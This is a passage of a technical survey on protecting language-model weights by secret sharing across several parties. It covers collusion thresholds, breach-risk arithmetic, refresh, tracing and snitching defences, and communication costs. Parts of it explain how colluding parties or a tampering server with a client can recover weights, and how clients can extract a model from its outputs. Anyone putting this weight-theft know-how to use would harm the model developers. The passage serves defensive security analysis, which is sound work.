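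A group can prevent the others from rebuilding the weights only if at most t parties remain outside it, so it must have at least n − t members. For one party to have a veto, t must be n − 1. Honest-majority protocols have t below n/2, so blocking a rebuild takes more than half of the parties. These protocols cannot meet the goal that Martic and colleagues set, which is consent to every pass through the model. Additive sharing among all n parties can meet it, provided that no dealer can help a smaller group.

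In the protocol of Knott and colleagues, the owner's last step is to discard the original value after sharing it. An owner who skips this step still has the original, so the other parties have no veto, even with additive sharing.

Dong and colleagues allow the three computing parties to be the owner, the client and a dealer. The client and the dealer could then collude to rebuild the owner's model, since any two of the three parties are enough.

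### The effort of colluding

Moving the shares takes little time. With 64-bit numbers, each weight takes eight bytes, so an additive share of a model with 70 billion weights is about 560 GB. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry this in about seven and a half minutes. With 32-bit numbers, the file size and transfer time halve. A party in a replicated scheme stores two such files, but its partner lacks only one of the three numbers for each weight, so only one file has to be sent. The colluders then add the files together, which is a trivial computation for any machine that can run the model.

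They can often send much less, because developers can create shares with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Knott and colleagues have the parties generate pseudorandom numbers that sum to zero, and the party with the weights adds the weights to its own numbers. Every other share consists entirely of generator output, so its holder can pass on the seeds that produced it, typically 16 bytes each, instead of 560 GB.

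The same shortcut can spare every pair in a replicated scheme from transferring the large file. Suppose the developer generates two of the three numbers behind each weight from two seeds and calculates the third by subtraction. The first party holds both seeded numbers, and the second and third parties each hold the calculated number and a different one of the seeded numbers. Any pair that colludes includes the second or third party, which lacks only one seeded number, and its partner can send the seed for it.

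A developer can remove the shortcut by generating the shares from true randomness and distributing them at full size. Colluders would then have to move hundreds of gigabytes, which a network monitor is more likely to detect, though it could not stop someone from carrying the shares out on a disk.

### The probability of a breach

Suppose, for illustration, that each party independently has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, either because an intruder steals its shares or because its own management hands them over. A single organisation holding the whole model would then have a 5% chance of losing it that year.

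If each party independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, two parties holding additive shares are both compromised with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If any two of three parties can rebuild the model, the chance that exactly two are compromised is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.7125%, and the chance that all three are is 0.0125%. The total is about 0.73%, almost triple the two-party risk, even though another organisation is involved. The same figure applies to two computing parties and a dealer, if the dealer is as easy to compromise as they are. If rebuilding the model takes three of five parties, the risk is about 0.12%.

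These numbers fall quickly as the threshold rises because the calculation assumes that compromises are independent. If there is also a 1% chance of a single event that exposes every party, the risk for two of two becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 1.25%, which is five times as high. For three of five it becomes about 1.11%, more than nine times as high. With five of five, independent compromises would succeed about once in three million years, but the shared event keeps the risk at 1%. Adding more parties can't reduce the risk below the chance that something compromises all of them together.

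A single cause can expose several parties' shares at once. Parties that rent machines from the same cloud company all depend on its administrators. A government can order every party in its jurisdiction to hand over its share. In the framework of Knott and colleagues, every party runs the same code and must use the same type of device, either CPUs or GPUs, so a flaw in the code could expose every share even if the organisations are independent. Their speed tests ran the parties as separate processes on one machine, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but anyone who controlled that machine would have had all the shares.

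If the shares never change, the risk also grows over time, because an intruder can steal one this year and another five years later. With a 5% annual chance of compromise, the chance that a given party is compromised at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. When two parties hold shares and both shares are needed, the ten-year risk is therefore about 16%, not the 2.5% found by multiplying the annual risk by ten. Knott et al. and Gupta et al. assume a static adversary, who chooses which parties to corrupt before the protocol begins and never corrupts more than the permitted number. Their proofs don't cover an intruder who eventually collects every share. The usual remedy is to refresh the shares so that old and new ones can't be combined to rebuild the model.

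The next table lists these risks alongside the service's downtime if each party were offline 1% of the time, again independently. It assumes the standard method for multiplying Shamir shares, which needs all five parties when t = 2.

| Parties needed to rebuild | Annual risk, independent | Annual risk with 1% common cause | Ten-year risk, independent, same shares | Service down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
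| Two of two, additive | 0.25% | 1.25% | 16% | 2.0% |
| Any two of three, replicated | 0.73% | 1.72% | 35% | 3.0% |
| Any three of five, Shamir | 0.12% | 1.11% | 32% | 4.9% |
| Five of five, additive | 0.00003% | 1.00% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Under three-of-five sharing, an attacker needs the shares of three parties to rebuild the weights, but running the model takes all five, so losing any one of them interrupts it. If Beaver triples were prepared in advance, any three parties could run the model, and downtime would fall to about 0.001%.

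The weights can also become unrecoverable if too many shares are permanently lost. Any t + 1 parties can rebuild the weights, and any n − t can make rebuilding impossible by destroying their shares. Three-of-five sharing therefore survives the loss of any two shares, while five-of-five sharing survives none. The two thresholds add up to n + 1, so for a given n, raising the number of parties needed to steal the model lowers the number needed to block its recovery by the same amount.

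### Parties that break the rules

The coalitions discussed so far follow the protocol and pool what they hold. If a party also tampers with the computation, a smaller coalition may be enough to rebuild the model. Most systems don't protect against this. Cheng and colleagues list 15 frameworks for secure Transformer inference, including their own, and only two, Privformer and Mosformer, are designed to withstand malicious parties.

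A client and one corrupt server can recover weights by tampering with the computation, even if the servers hold the weights in additive shares and no second server cooperates. Suppose the model's last matrix turns two activations, 3 and 1, into scores for two words, and the rows of the matrix are (4, 2) and (5, 7). The client receives scores of 3 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 17 and 3 × 2 + 1 × 7 = 13. The client sends the same prompt again, and the corrupt server adds 1 to its share of the first activation. This changes the activation from 3 to 4, so the client receives scores of 21 and 15. The differences, 4 and 2, are the first row of the secret matrix. Adding 1 to the second activation instead would reveal the second row.

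A client can recover the last matrix from its queries only if it receives the score of every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 2 70B, 8,192 activations enter that matrix and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so about 8,200 queries would reveal some 262 million weights, less than half a percent of the model. Earlier matrices are harder to recover because softmax and other nonlinear steps lie between them and the output.

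Message authentication codes can detect such changes. Each shared value x has a tag, equal to x multiplied by a secret key that is also split into shares. Suppose the modulus is 17, x is 12 and the key is 5, so the tag is 60, or 9 modulo 17. If a party raises x to 13, the correct tag becomes 65, or 14 modulo 17. To escape detection, the party would have to raise the tag by 5, the value of the key, which it doesn't know. It has a 1 in 17 chance of guessing correctly, and the chance is negligible with the much larger numbers used in a real system. Pentyala and colleagues say their own system would need to add such codes to protect against active adversaries.

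Cheng and colleagues combine these codes with other checks, because a server in their protocol can also cheat when it produces FSS keys. The two servers that receive a pair of keys expand them into shares of a list that should contain a single 1, at a secret position, and zeros everywhere else. They also hold shares of the position. If the 1 were at position 5 but the corrupt server gave them shares of 6, their calculations would go wrong undetected. So the two servers check that the entries add up to 1. They also multiply each entry by its position, add the results and subtract the total from the claimed position, which should give 0. In this example they would get 6 − 5 = 1 and stop. A further proof generated with the keys ensures that at most one entry is nonzero.

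A server could still cheat later, when it uses the keys. To catch this, Cheng and colleagues have every pair of servers carry out each comparison. If one of the three servers is corrupt, one pair is still honest, and the final check detects any result that differs from that pair's.

In Mosformer, the honest servers abort when a check fails, so a malicious server can still shut down the service. Any two of the three servers can rebuild the weights from their files, the same threshold as in the weaker, semi-honest system of Dong and colleagues.

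A published protocol may be less secure than expected even when every party follows it. Gupta and colleagues argue that CrypTen does not provide standard two-party security because its parties truncate their shares locally, a shortcut other researchers have found insecure. Their own system uses an exact truncation protocol, which adds overhead. An organisation that relies on a threshold therefore has to check the software as well as the security proof.

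### What the answers reveal

A client with no shares can still learn something about the model, because the output of each query contains information about the weights. Using outputs to reconstruct or imitate a model is called model extraction. Gupta and colleagues promise only that the client learns nothing beyond the outputs, and they treat extraction as a separate problem. Liu and colleagues also exclude attacks that use only the model's predictions. A higher threshold or protection against malicious parties doesn't prevent extraction, because the client is using correct answers to permitted queries.

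Some of the leakage comes from the model's structure. A language model multiplies its last set of activations by a matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. If there are 8,192 activations and 32,000 tokens, every list of 32,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 8,192 rows. A client who collects somewhat more than 8,192 lists can count the independent rows, which gives the model's width, and can recover the matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates. Researchers have done this with commercial language models whose interfaces exposed enough information about the scores. The tampering attack above is more powerful because it removes this unknown change.

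Someone who only wants a useful substitute can train another model on the original's answers to queries. This requires only the text of the answers, not the model's scores. It copies the original's behaviour but not its weights, and the copy may be worse on tasks that the queries didn't cover. Colluding parties instead get the original model with all its abilities, including any that the official service blocks.

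The parties can reduce the leakage by returning only the chosen token instead of all the scores. They would have to pick the token while the scores are still in shares, which takes further comparisons. They can also add noise, as in Jarin's system, where a trusted aggregator combines the workers' results and adds noise before the client sees them. The noise is meant to prevent membership inference, in which a client works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It reduced the accuracy of that attack by up to 9.02% on a set of hospital records. Enough noise would also hinder extraction, but it would make the answers less useful to honest clients.

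A company that runs an ordinary model service can inspect prompts for signs of systematic copying. Computing parties that hold the prompt only in shares can't do this without further computation on the shares, so the client's privacy also hides attempts to extract the model. The parties can still count each client's queries and enforce a limit, because the model can't run on shares without them. The slow computation also limits extraction, since a million consecutive passes at 27 seconds each would take 312 days.

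## Detecting, deterring and containing collusion

A protocol's checks cannot stop parties from pooling their shares outside the protocol, so cryptographers have tried other defences. These include making stolen shares expire, producing evidence against parties that leak shares, and cutting off the channels colluders use. Several of these work against thieves or protect a stored key, but none prevents t + 1 willing parties from rebuilding a model they hold in a form they can run.

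### Refreshing the shares

Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung proposed proactive secret sharing in 1991, and Amir Herzberg and colleagues developed it further in 1995. The parties periodically replace their shares with new shares of the same secret. In the earlier Shamir example, the secret was 12, the line was y = 12 + 5x modulo 17, and the three parties held 0, 5 and 10. To refresh these shares, the parties add a random line that passes through zero, such as y = 3x, which adds 3, 6 and 9 to their shares. The new shares are 3, 11 and 2 (10 + 9 = 19, which is 2 modulo 17). They lie on the line y = 12 + 8x, which still gives 12 at x = 0.

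An intruder who stole the first party's 0 before the refresh and the second party's 11 after it has points from two different lines. Joining them gives a secret of 6, which is wrong, and every value from 0 to 16 remains equally likely. In practice each party contributes its own line through zero, so an outsider can't predict the total even if some contributions are poorly chosen. The parties must then erase their old shares and the heights they exchanged, because an intruder could use either to get two points on the same line. They must also check that every contributed line passes through zero, since one that doesn't would change every weight it was added to.

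Refreshing the shares is a strong defence against slow theft. If each party has a 5% annual chance of compromise, refreshing once a year cuts the ten-year risk from 16% to about 2.5% for two-of-two sharing, and from 32% to about 1.2% for three-of-five sharing. The lower figures assume that every intrusion ends before the next refresh, since an intruder who stays inside a party receives its new share too. Refreshing also does not protect against a single event that exposes all the parties at once.

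A refresh doesn't stop collusion either, because a rebuilt copy of the weights still works afterwards. The parties can even collude with old shares they were supposed to erase, since nobody can verify that a party has deleted a file. The old 0 and 5 still give 12 many years later. So raising t during a refresh doesn't stop parties that kept their old shares from combining them under the old threshold. A refresh also doesn't protect masked weights that a party recorded during earlier queries, because the weights never change and the old masks still reveal them.

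Refreshing the shares is manageable even for a model with 70 billion weights, where each party's shares take up 560 GB. If each party sends a full set of heights to every other party, three parties exchange 6 × 560 GB, or about 3.4 TB, per refresh, and nine parties exchange 72 × 560 GB, or about 40 TB. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, each party would need about 15 minutes to send its data if there are three parties, and about an hour if there are nine. With additive shares, two parties can instead agree on a fresh 16-byte seed and expand it into 70 billion random numbers, which one party adds to its shares and the other subtracts. This requires almost no traffic, but each party still has to rewrite its 560 GB. If nine parties hold shares of a 32-byte decryption key instead of the weights, they exchange only about 2.3 kilobytes in total per refresh.

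### Tracing leaked shares

With ordinary secret sharing, a developer who finds a leaked share can't prove who leaked it. In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021) imagine a buyer who offers each server $100 for a disguised version of its share. The buyer also provides a program that restores the secret from enough of these submissions. A server that sells has little to fear in court, because the developer created all the shares and could have forged the evidence.

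Their remedy is to build each share from two parts. One part contains information that only the server knows, so the developer can't frame the server. The other hides a secret that only the developer knows, which lets the developer trace a leak. A tracing algorithm then identifies a guilty server and produces evidence for a judge. Tracing is impossible without the submissions, and the algorithm also needs the buyer's program, so the developer must get hold of both. This could happen if the buyer was working for the developer, resold the material, or was caught by the police.

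Several of the conditions fit a shared model badly. The construction requires at least four shares to rebuild the secret, which rules out the two- and three-party systems used for most shared inference. It also covers only groups too small to rebuild the secret themselves. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan note that tracing is meaningless for a larger group, which doesn't need a buyer's program. They leave for future work the case in which the servers and buyer use MPC to recover the secret without handing over any shares. Operators of a shared model already have the software and connections to do this.

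Goyal, Song and Srinivasan also extend tracing to servers that compute on shared data. These servers could sell shares of intermediate values instead of the original shares, so the intermediate shares must be traceable too. This makes the guarantee much weaker. When five servers store the data, four are needed to rebuild it, and the buyer's program always works, their formula gives about a 0.83 chance of catching a traitor, up to a constant factor. For computation, the size of the circuit replaces a 1 in the formula's denominator. With one operation for each weight of a 70-billion-weight model, the chance falls to about one in 28 billion. This is a guaranteed minimum and the real chance could be higher, but the guarantee is too weak for a developer to use as the basis for threatening a lawsuit.

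The shares are also large. Hoffmann notes in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* that their size grows with the square of the secret's size. This is manageable for a 32-byte key, but a 140 GB weight file treated as a single secret would need shares of around 10²³ bytes.

Hoffmann reports that Boneh, Partap and Rotem reduced the shares to twice the size of the secret in 2024 by changing the problem. In their version, the colluders build and sell a program that contains too few leaked shares to rebuild the secret, and the buyer supplies the rest. The tracer identifies the leaked shares just by running the program on made-up inputs.

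In the Shamir example, suppose the program contains the first party's original share, a height of 0 at position 1. The tracer enters a share at position 3 with a height of 10, and the program returns 12. When the tracer changes the height to 11, the program returns 3, an increase of 8 modulo 17. The increase would have been 15 if the program had contained the second party's share, so the leaked share must be the first party's.

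In the real scheme, the positions are large random numbers that the parties keep secret. The tracer has only a scrambled version of each, so it can recognise a position extracted from the program but can't invent one to accuse an innocent party. This protection doesn't cover a developer who created the shares and remembers the positions, because Hoffmann's definition assumes that the developer shared the secret honestly. Secret positions would also be a problem for computing on the shares, since the standard way to multiply Shamir shares uses positions that all the parties know.

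*Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that colluders can easily build programs that defeat the tracing guarantees of all previous traceable schemes. It proposes stronger definitions and constructions that meet them. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) addresses the reliance on a tracer with private keys. In its schemes, a threshold number of parties trace the leak together and anyone can check the result.

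A group of t + 1 parties can still rebuild the model in private without leaving a trace. If they sell it, the weights don't identify them, because any other group of t + 1 parties would rebuild the same weights. Secret-sharing a decryption key has the same problem. Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* that in existing systems, a group large enough to decrypt can sell a key that reveals nothing about who sold it.

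### Turning colluders against each other

Another approach relies on colluders to inform on each other. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which rebuilding the secret gives at least one colluder proof that it happened. That colluder can take the proof to a judge, such as a blockchain program that holds a deposit from each party and confiscates cheaters' deposits.

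The proof comes from a puzzle based on a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. Computing a hash is easy, but the only practical way to find an input that produces a particular hash is to try one candidate after another. In the version where every party must take part in rebuilding:

- Each party chooses a long random number and the developer chooses a short one.
- The parties use MPC to combine their long numbers, add the developer's short number and hash the result. The judge receives the hash.
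- They repeat this many times. The developer encrypts the secret with a key derived from all the short numbers and gives the parties the encrypted version.

To rebuild the secret, the parties pool their long numbers, and one of them searches for the short numbers that give the right hashes. Each one it finds gives it an input that matches a hash held by the judge. Nobody could have found that input unless every party had revealed its long number, so the input proves that they colluded. Nobody can use it to frame an honest party, because if one party keeps its number secret, the combined number remains random to everyone else, even if the developer and all the other parties work together.

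Colluders could avoid creating this evidence by doing the whole search inside MPC, where no party would see the winning input. Dziembowski and colleagues assume that this is too slow. Suppose colluders can compute at most about a trillion (2⁴⁰) hashes inside MPC. With 128 repetitions, setting up the scheme takes only 128 hashes inside MPC, but rebuilding the secret takes about nine trillion hashes. A graphics card that computes 10 billion hashes per second outside MPC could do this in about 15 minutes, but colluders who stayed inside MPC could not finish.

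This could work for a stored model because only a short key depends on the puzzle, so the encrypted weight file can be any size. But after the parties have lawfully rebuilt the secret, the same evidence no longer proves collusion. Dziembowski and colleagues have in mind secrets that are meant to become public later, such as sealed bids and embargoed documents. In Forethought's nine-member proposal, the evidence would be useful only until the members first agreed to decrypt the weights.

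The scheme doesn't suit a model that runs on shares. To get shares of the weights from the puzzle without exposing the weights, the parties would have to solve the puzzle inside MPC, which the scheme assumes they can't do. The developer could also give them ordinary shares of the weights, but colluders would then use those and ignore the puzzle.

Snitching also fails if a single adversary controls enough parties to rebuild the secret, because it has no reason to inform on itself, or if the colluding parties trust each other completely. Colluders might also ask a third party they all trust to solve the puzzle and return only the secret. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) extend the scheme to cover this attack and remove the need for honest parties to compute hashes inside MPC.

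Colluders can also punish informers. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies groups whose members make binding agreements to pay a penalty if they inform. It proves that no whistleblowing scheme can be unconditionally secure against such groups, even if informers are anonymous and can identify every colluder. The paper's own protocol deters colluders whose deposits are larger than the ones it requires, up to a limit that grows with the number of parties needed to collude. For example, if rebuilding takes three parties and each has deposited $10 million, the protocol would deter collusion backed by deposits of roughly $30 million, which companies could exceed if they wanted a frontier model badly enough.

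Deposits influence only parties that care about losing them. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) considers malicious parties as well as rational ones. The distinction matters here because a government that seizes an operator's share risks no deposit of its own.

### Preventing communication

Collusion-free protocols aim to stop dishonest parties from coordinating at all. In *Collusion-Free Protocols* (2005), Lepinski, Micali and shelat had games such as poker in mind, where two players who secretly compare hands can cheat the rest. Making every message public isn't enough, because a party can hide information in the random choices that go into its messages. The designer can't ban randomness, because secure protocols need it.

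Lepinski and colleagues solve this by making all the random choices before the game begins. The players put unpredictable numbers in sealed envelopes and lay them all on the table before anyone receives one. Each player's later messages depend on numbers from the other players that its accomplices couldn't have known in advance. Once play starts, the players communicate only by public broadcast, and apart from its moves in the game, each player has only one message it can send without causing honest players to abort. Lepinski and colleagues also prove that some games have no collusion-free protocol with broadcast alone, so the envelopes are essential.

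The guarantee holds only if the players have no other way to communicate during the game. Even if each sat in a metal cage that blocked radio signals, they could still signal by coughing or by timing their messages. According to *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (2008), computers can't easily replace the physical equipment used in such protocols. For example, someone would have to generate the randomness for an electronic ballot box, and the security of the entire protocol would depend on trusting that person. The paper calls the engineering needed for a physical version "daunting" and instead proposes sending all messages through a mediator that removes hidden signals.

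Neither approach protects a shared model, because Lepinski and colleagues allow players to talk freely before and after the game. A share of the weights, unlike a poker hand, is still useful after the game ends. The operators would have to remain isolated for as long as any of them kept a share, which companies that run internet services can't do. Even a mediator that carried all the model's traffic couldn't stop an employee from taking a disk to another operator.

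### Separating the organisations

The remaining defences are institutional. A developer can choose operators with different owners, in different countries, that use different cloud companies and different software. Each difference removes a shared cause of failure, such as a cloud administrator, a court or a software bug. Independent implementations of the protocol are harder to arrange than separate clouds, because their results have to be exactly compatible, including in how they round numbers. If there is a dealer, it has to be separate from the operators too. Distance between operators slows the model down.

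Auditors can check who has access to the machines, whether two operators share a supplier, and whether unusually large files have left the network, but they can't prove that nobody made a copy. Watching for large files helps only if the developer did not generate the shares from short seeds. Hardware that prevents its share from being exported would make copying harder, but it would require trusting the manufacturer.

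Contracts can provide for damages, but how well these deter collusion depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a copy is worth $78 million to each colluder, the estimate Nevo cited for the cost of training GPT-4, and there is a 10% chance that the developer can prove what they did. The penalty must then exceed $780 million for colluders to lose money on average. A small operator couldn't pay that, so the most it can lose is everything it owns. Governments can also change the law or refuse to appear in court, which makes contracts a poor defence against the seizure that Forethought's proposal is meant to prevent.

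Two-operator systems already exist for collecting statistics. In 2024, Mozilla tested a way of measuring advertising in Firefox that split each browser's report into shares for two servers. Mozilla ran one server, and the Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, ran the other. Each server added up its shares from many browsers, and combining the two sums gave a total without exposing any individual report. The operators were separate legal entities with their own staff and reputations, but users still had to trust them not to combine their shares of individual reports.

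This is evidence that independent organisations can run such a service together, but only weak evidence that they would resist colluding to obtain a valuable model. A single advertising report is worth almost nothing, and the servers can delete their shares once they have added them up. Operators of a shared model would jointly hold one extremely valuable secret for as long as the service ran.

### Several points of theft instead of one

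These measures still rely on the parties' promise not to collude, which is a fair objection because cryptography was supposed to make such promises unnecessary. However, secret sharing doesn't need the promise to be perfect, since a thief must steal shares from several parties to get the model. It also gives defenders time to respond. Discovering the theft of a complete model the next day is too late, but if only one share is stolen, the parties can make it useless by refreshing theirs, provided that they notice before the thief has enough shares to reconstruct the model.

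Splitting the weights between operators can be as safe as leaving them with the developer, even if each operator is less secure than the developer. A single holder with a 5% annual chance of compromise is about as safe as two independent holders with a 22% chance each, if both shares are needed to rebuild the model (0.22 × 0.22 is about 5%). If any two of three independent holders can rebuild it, each could have a chance of about 13% for the same overall risk.

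The security gained by splitting a model between parties depends heavily on how independent they are. If two parties each have a 5% annual risk of being breached, the risk that both are breached is 0.25%, assuming that breaking into one makes it no easier to break into the other. But an attacker skilled enough to breach the first is probably skilled enough to breach the second. If its chance of doing so is 50%, the combined risk is 2.5%, only half the risk of one party holding the whole model. Using different software and suppliers helps because it forces the attacker to find a second way in.

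The reply is much weaker for collusion by the operators themselves. Two companies pool their shares by agreement, because both gain from it, so their decisions aren't independent. An estimate based on past break-ins doesn't account for such agreements. Adding operators helps only if some of them would lose from the deal. A competitor of the other operators might not lose, since it would receive the model too. An organisation that wants the model kept under control, such as a regulator, has a better reason to refuse, but its refusal matters only if the others need its share.

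Keeping an ordinary copy of the model can cancel the security gained by splitting it. Suppose a developer splits its model between two parties, with a 0.25% annual risk that both shares are stolen, but keeps the original on a server with a 5% annual risk of theft. The total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9975, or about 5.2%, slightly higher than before the split. To gain anything from sharing, the developer has to delete every complete copy, including backups and saved versions from training, or protect those copies much better than it protected the original.

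## How communication grows with model size

Running a shared model requires messages between the parties for every token, and the number of weights suggests a discouraging total. LLaMA-7B has 6.7 billion weights. If two parties multiply by using Beaver triples, each must send the other its share of w − b for every weight w. At 64 bits, or eight bytes, that is 53.6 GB in each direction, or about 107 GB for one pass through the model. A language model needs a new pass for each token it generates, so an answer of 100 tokens would take nearly 11 TB. (This figure and the other traffic estimates that follow are original arithmetic, based on the models' published dimensions and on published test results.)

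### Opening the weights once

The parties can avoid almost all of this traffic because an unchanged weight can keep the same mask b for every token. They can open w − b once during setup and store it, then open only masked activations.

In LLaMA-7B, a token's activations enter the weight matrices of each layer at four points. At three of them the activations are a vector of 4,096 numbers, and at the fourth a vector of 11,008, for a total of 23,296 numbers per layer, or about 750,000 for the whole model. If two parties each send eight bytes per number, the matrix products need 12 MB of communication per token, about 9,000 times less than 107 GB. The dealer still has to supply new values of a and c for every token, but only as many as there are activations.

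Some systems appear to open the masked weights again for every query. Dong and colleagues ran MPCFormer on the smallest version of GPT-2 and measured 4.0, 5.0 and 7.3 GB of traffic for prompts of 16, 32 and 64 tokens. Extending that trend back to an empty prompt leaves about 3 GB of fixed traffic. Two parties exchange 2 GB to open the model's 124 million masked weights, or 2.6 GB if they open the vocabulary table twice, once to read tokens in and once to score the next token. Opening the weights therefore probably accounts for most of the fixed traffic.

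The three-party system of Dong and colleagues uses replicated sharing, which never sends the weights. It sent 1.9, 3.8 and 7.8 GB in the same tests, so its traffic was nearly proportional to prompt length. It sent less than half as much as MPCFormer for 16 tokens but slightly more for 64. Dong and colleagues attribute their shrinking advantage to the communication needed to look up tokens in secret. MPCFormer's fixed traffic is probably another reason, because a longer prompt spreads it over more tokens.

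### Layers times width

A matrix with d inputs and d outputs contains d² weights, but the parties exchange messages only about the inputs and outputs. A LLaMA-7B layer has a width d of 4,096 and about 12d² weights, and its matrices produce about 10d outputs per token. In a model with L layers, the number of weights grows as L·d² and the traffic as L·d, so doubling the width quadruples the weights but only doubles the traffic. Doubling the number of layers doubles both.

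With three parties and replicated shares, each party sends one number per matrix output, for a total of 24 bytes per output. LLaMA-7B's matrices produce 42,496 outputs per layer and another 32,000 at the end, when the model scores its vocabulary. That makes about 1.39 million outputs, or 33 MB, per token. The table gives the same calculation for two larger models, along with the communication needed to open every masked weight for comparison.

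| Model | L × d | L·d relative to LLaMA-7B | Weights relative to LLaMA-7B | Matrix-product traffic per token, three parties | Opening every masked weight, two parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 | 1 | 1 | 33 MB | 107 GB |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 | 5 | 10 | 162 MB | 1.1 TB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 × 16,384 = 2,064,384 | 16 | 60 | 480 MB | 6.5 TB |

How fast traffic grows depends on how designers enlarge a model. If they only make it wider, traffic grows as the square root of the number of weights. If they increase depth in proportion to width d, the number of weights grows as d³ and traffic as d², so traffic grows as the number of weights to the two-thirds power. The three models in the table follow the second pattern closely.

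*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* scales activation traffic with the square root of the number of weights when a system has published results for only one large model. This slightly underestimates traffic for models that also get deeper. The paper's estimates for the system of Dong and colleagues instead multiply traffic by ten between 7 and 70 billion weights, while L·d (layers times hidden width) grows by a factor of five.

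### Where the measured traffic goes

Matrix products account for a small part of the communication. Dong and colleagues measured 0.907 GB when LLaMA-7B read a four-token prompt and produced one token, and 1.794 GB when the prompt had eight tokens. Both come to about 225 MB per prompt token, compared with the 33 MB that the matrix products should need.

Producing a second token after the eight-token prompt added 2.06 GB of communication. This is about nine times 229 MB, which suggests that the system ran all nine tokens through the model again instead of reusing the stored keys and values. *A Graph-Based Analysis* uses 2.1 GB as the communication for each further token. A system that reused the stored keys and values would probably need closer to 0.23 GB at this length.

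Dong and colleagues don't divide the traffic by operation, but their results for smaller models allow a rough division. BERT-base needed 10.77 GB of traffic to process a sentence of 128 tokens. RoBERTa-base has the same number of layers and the same width, but its vocabulary has 50,265 entries instead of 30,522, and it needed 0.69 GB more. To look up each token, the parties compare it with the whole vocabulary, so the difference implies about 270 bytes per vocabulary entry for each token. At that rate, the lookup would take about 1.1 GB for BERT-base.

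Measurements at different sentence lengths give an estimate of the traffic from attention. BERT-base needed 4.88 GB for 64 tokens, 10.77 GB for 128 and 26.0 GB for 256, so traffic more than doubled each time the length doubled. In a curve fitted to these points, the part that grows with the square of the length is 2.3 GB at 128 tokens. BERT-base has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step. Each pair of tokens therefore produces 144 scores, and each score requires about 1 kilobyte of traffic.

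| Operation in BERT-base, 128 tokens | Estimated traffic | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Products with the weight matrices | 0.25 GB | 2% |
| Looking up tokens in the vocabulary | 1.1 GB | 10% |
| Attention scores, mostly softmax | 2.3 GB | 21% |
| GELU, normalisation, truncation and the rest | 7.1 GB | 66% |

GELU probably accounts for most of the last row. The model evaluates it 36,864 times per token, so if GELU were responsible for the whole row, the parties would send about 1.5 kilobytes per evaluation. The GELU method of Dong and colleagues uses three comparisons and several multiplications, and the comparisons can explain most of that traffic. Comparing 64-bit numbers with a fast addition circuit takes up to about 800 AND gates, and each of the three parties sends one bit per gate, for a total of up to about 300 bytes. A multiplication takes only 24 bytes before truncation. Their softmax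 also uses comparisons, about two per score, along with five squarings.

L·d is still a reasonable guide to traffic even though the matrix products account for so little of it, because the number of values passed through GELU also grows with the width of each layer. BERT-large has 2.7 times the L·d of BERT-base, 3.1 times the parameters and 2.5 times the traffic. The largest GPT-2 model that Dong and colleagues tested has 5 times the L·d of the smallest, but only 3.2 times the traffic. All GPT-2 models have the same vocabulary, and about 1.7 GB of the smallest model's 3.8 GB seems to come from work that doesn't grow with the layers.

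The rule is much less reliable between different kinds of model. BERT-base needed about 6.4 kilobytes per token for each unit of L·d, excluding the attention scores and the vocabulary. At this rate, LLaMA-7B would need about 840 MB per token, nearly four times what Dong and colleagues measured. LLaMA applies its activation function to 2.7d values per layer, compared with 4d in BERT, which would lower the estimate to around 600 MB. That is still close to three times the measured figure, so the measurement might cover one party's traffic instead of all three parties'. Dong and colleagues don't say which they counted. If it covers one party, the 33 MB of matrix-product traffic would be about 5% of the total instead of 15%.

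### Keys in place of messages

Function secret sharing (FSS) cuts the online traffic of a comparison to one opened number, or 16 bytes between two parties. But each comparison uses up a key of more than a kilobyte, which the dealer must deliver beforehand. The key is this large because it stores a 16-byte random number for each of the 63 levels of its tree.

The two-party system of Gupta and colleagues provides the best test of how these costs grow, because they ran it on models with 0.124 to 13 billion parameters. According to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, one pass took 12 GB of online traffic and 255 GB of keys for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 19 GB and 419 GB for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 1.9 times the parameters and 1.56 times the L·d. Its traffic was 1.58 times as high and its keys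 were 1.64 times as large, so both followed L·d much more closely than the number of parameters.

Across the whole range of model sizes, *A Graph-Based Analysis* finds that key size grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.72, and its projections imply a power of about 0.67 for traffic. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters rises 105-fold and L·d rises 22-fold, while the fitted curves imply about 23 times the traffic and 29 times the key size. When the researchers fitted the curves to only the three smaller models, the curves predicted the largest model's traffic to within 2.5% and its key size to within 5.3%.

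In these tests, the model provider held the unencrypted weights. Splitting the weights between the two parties should change the sizes only slightly, because the protocol already multiplies by masked weights and most of the key material is for the nonlinear steps.

FSS therefore moves most of the communication earlier without reducing the total. The keys were 21 to 22 times as large as the online traffic at both sizes. If a service answered 1,000 single-pass queries a day with the 7-billion-parameter model, the dealer would have to deliver 255 TB of keys every day. An answer with many tokens needs new keys for each token. Better protocols can shrink individual keys, as *FuseFSS* did, but a larger model will still need more keys because it has more activations.

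### Long prompts and the attention cache

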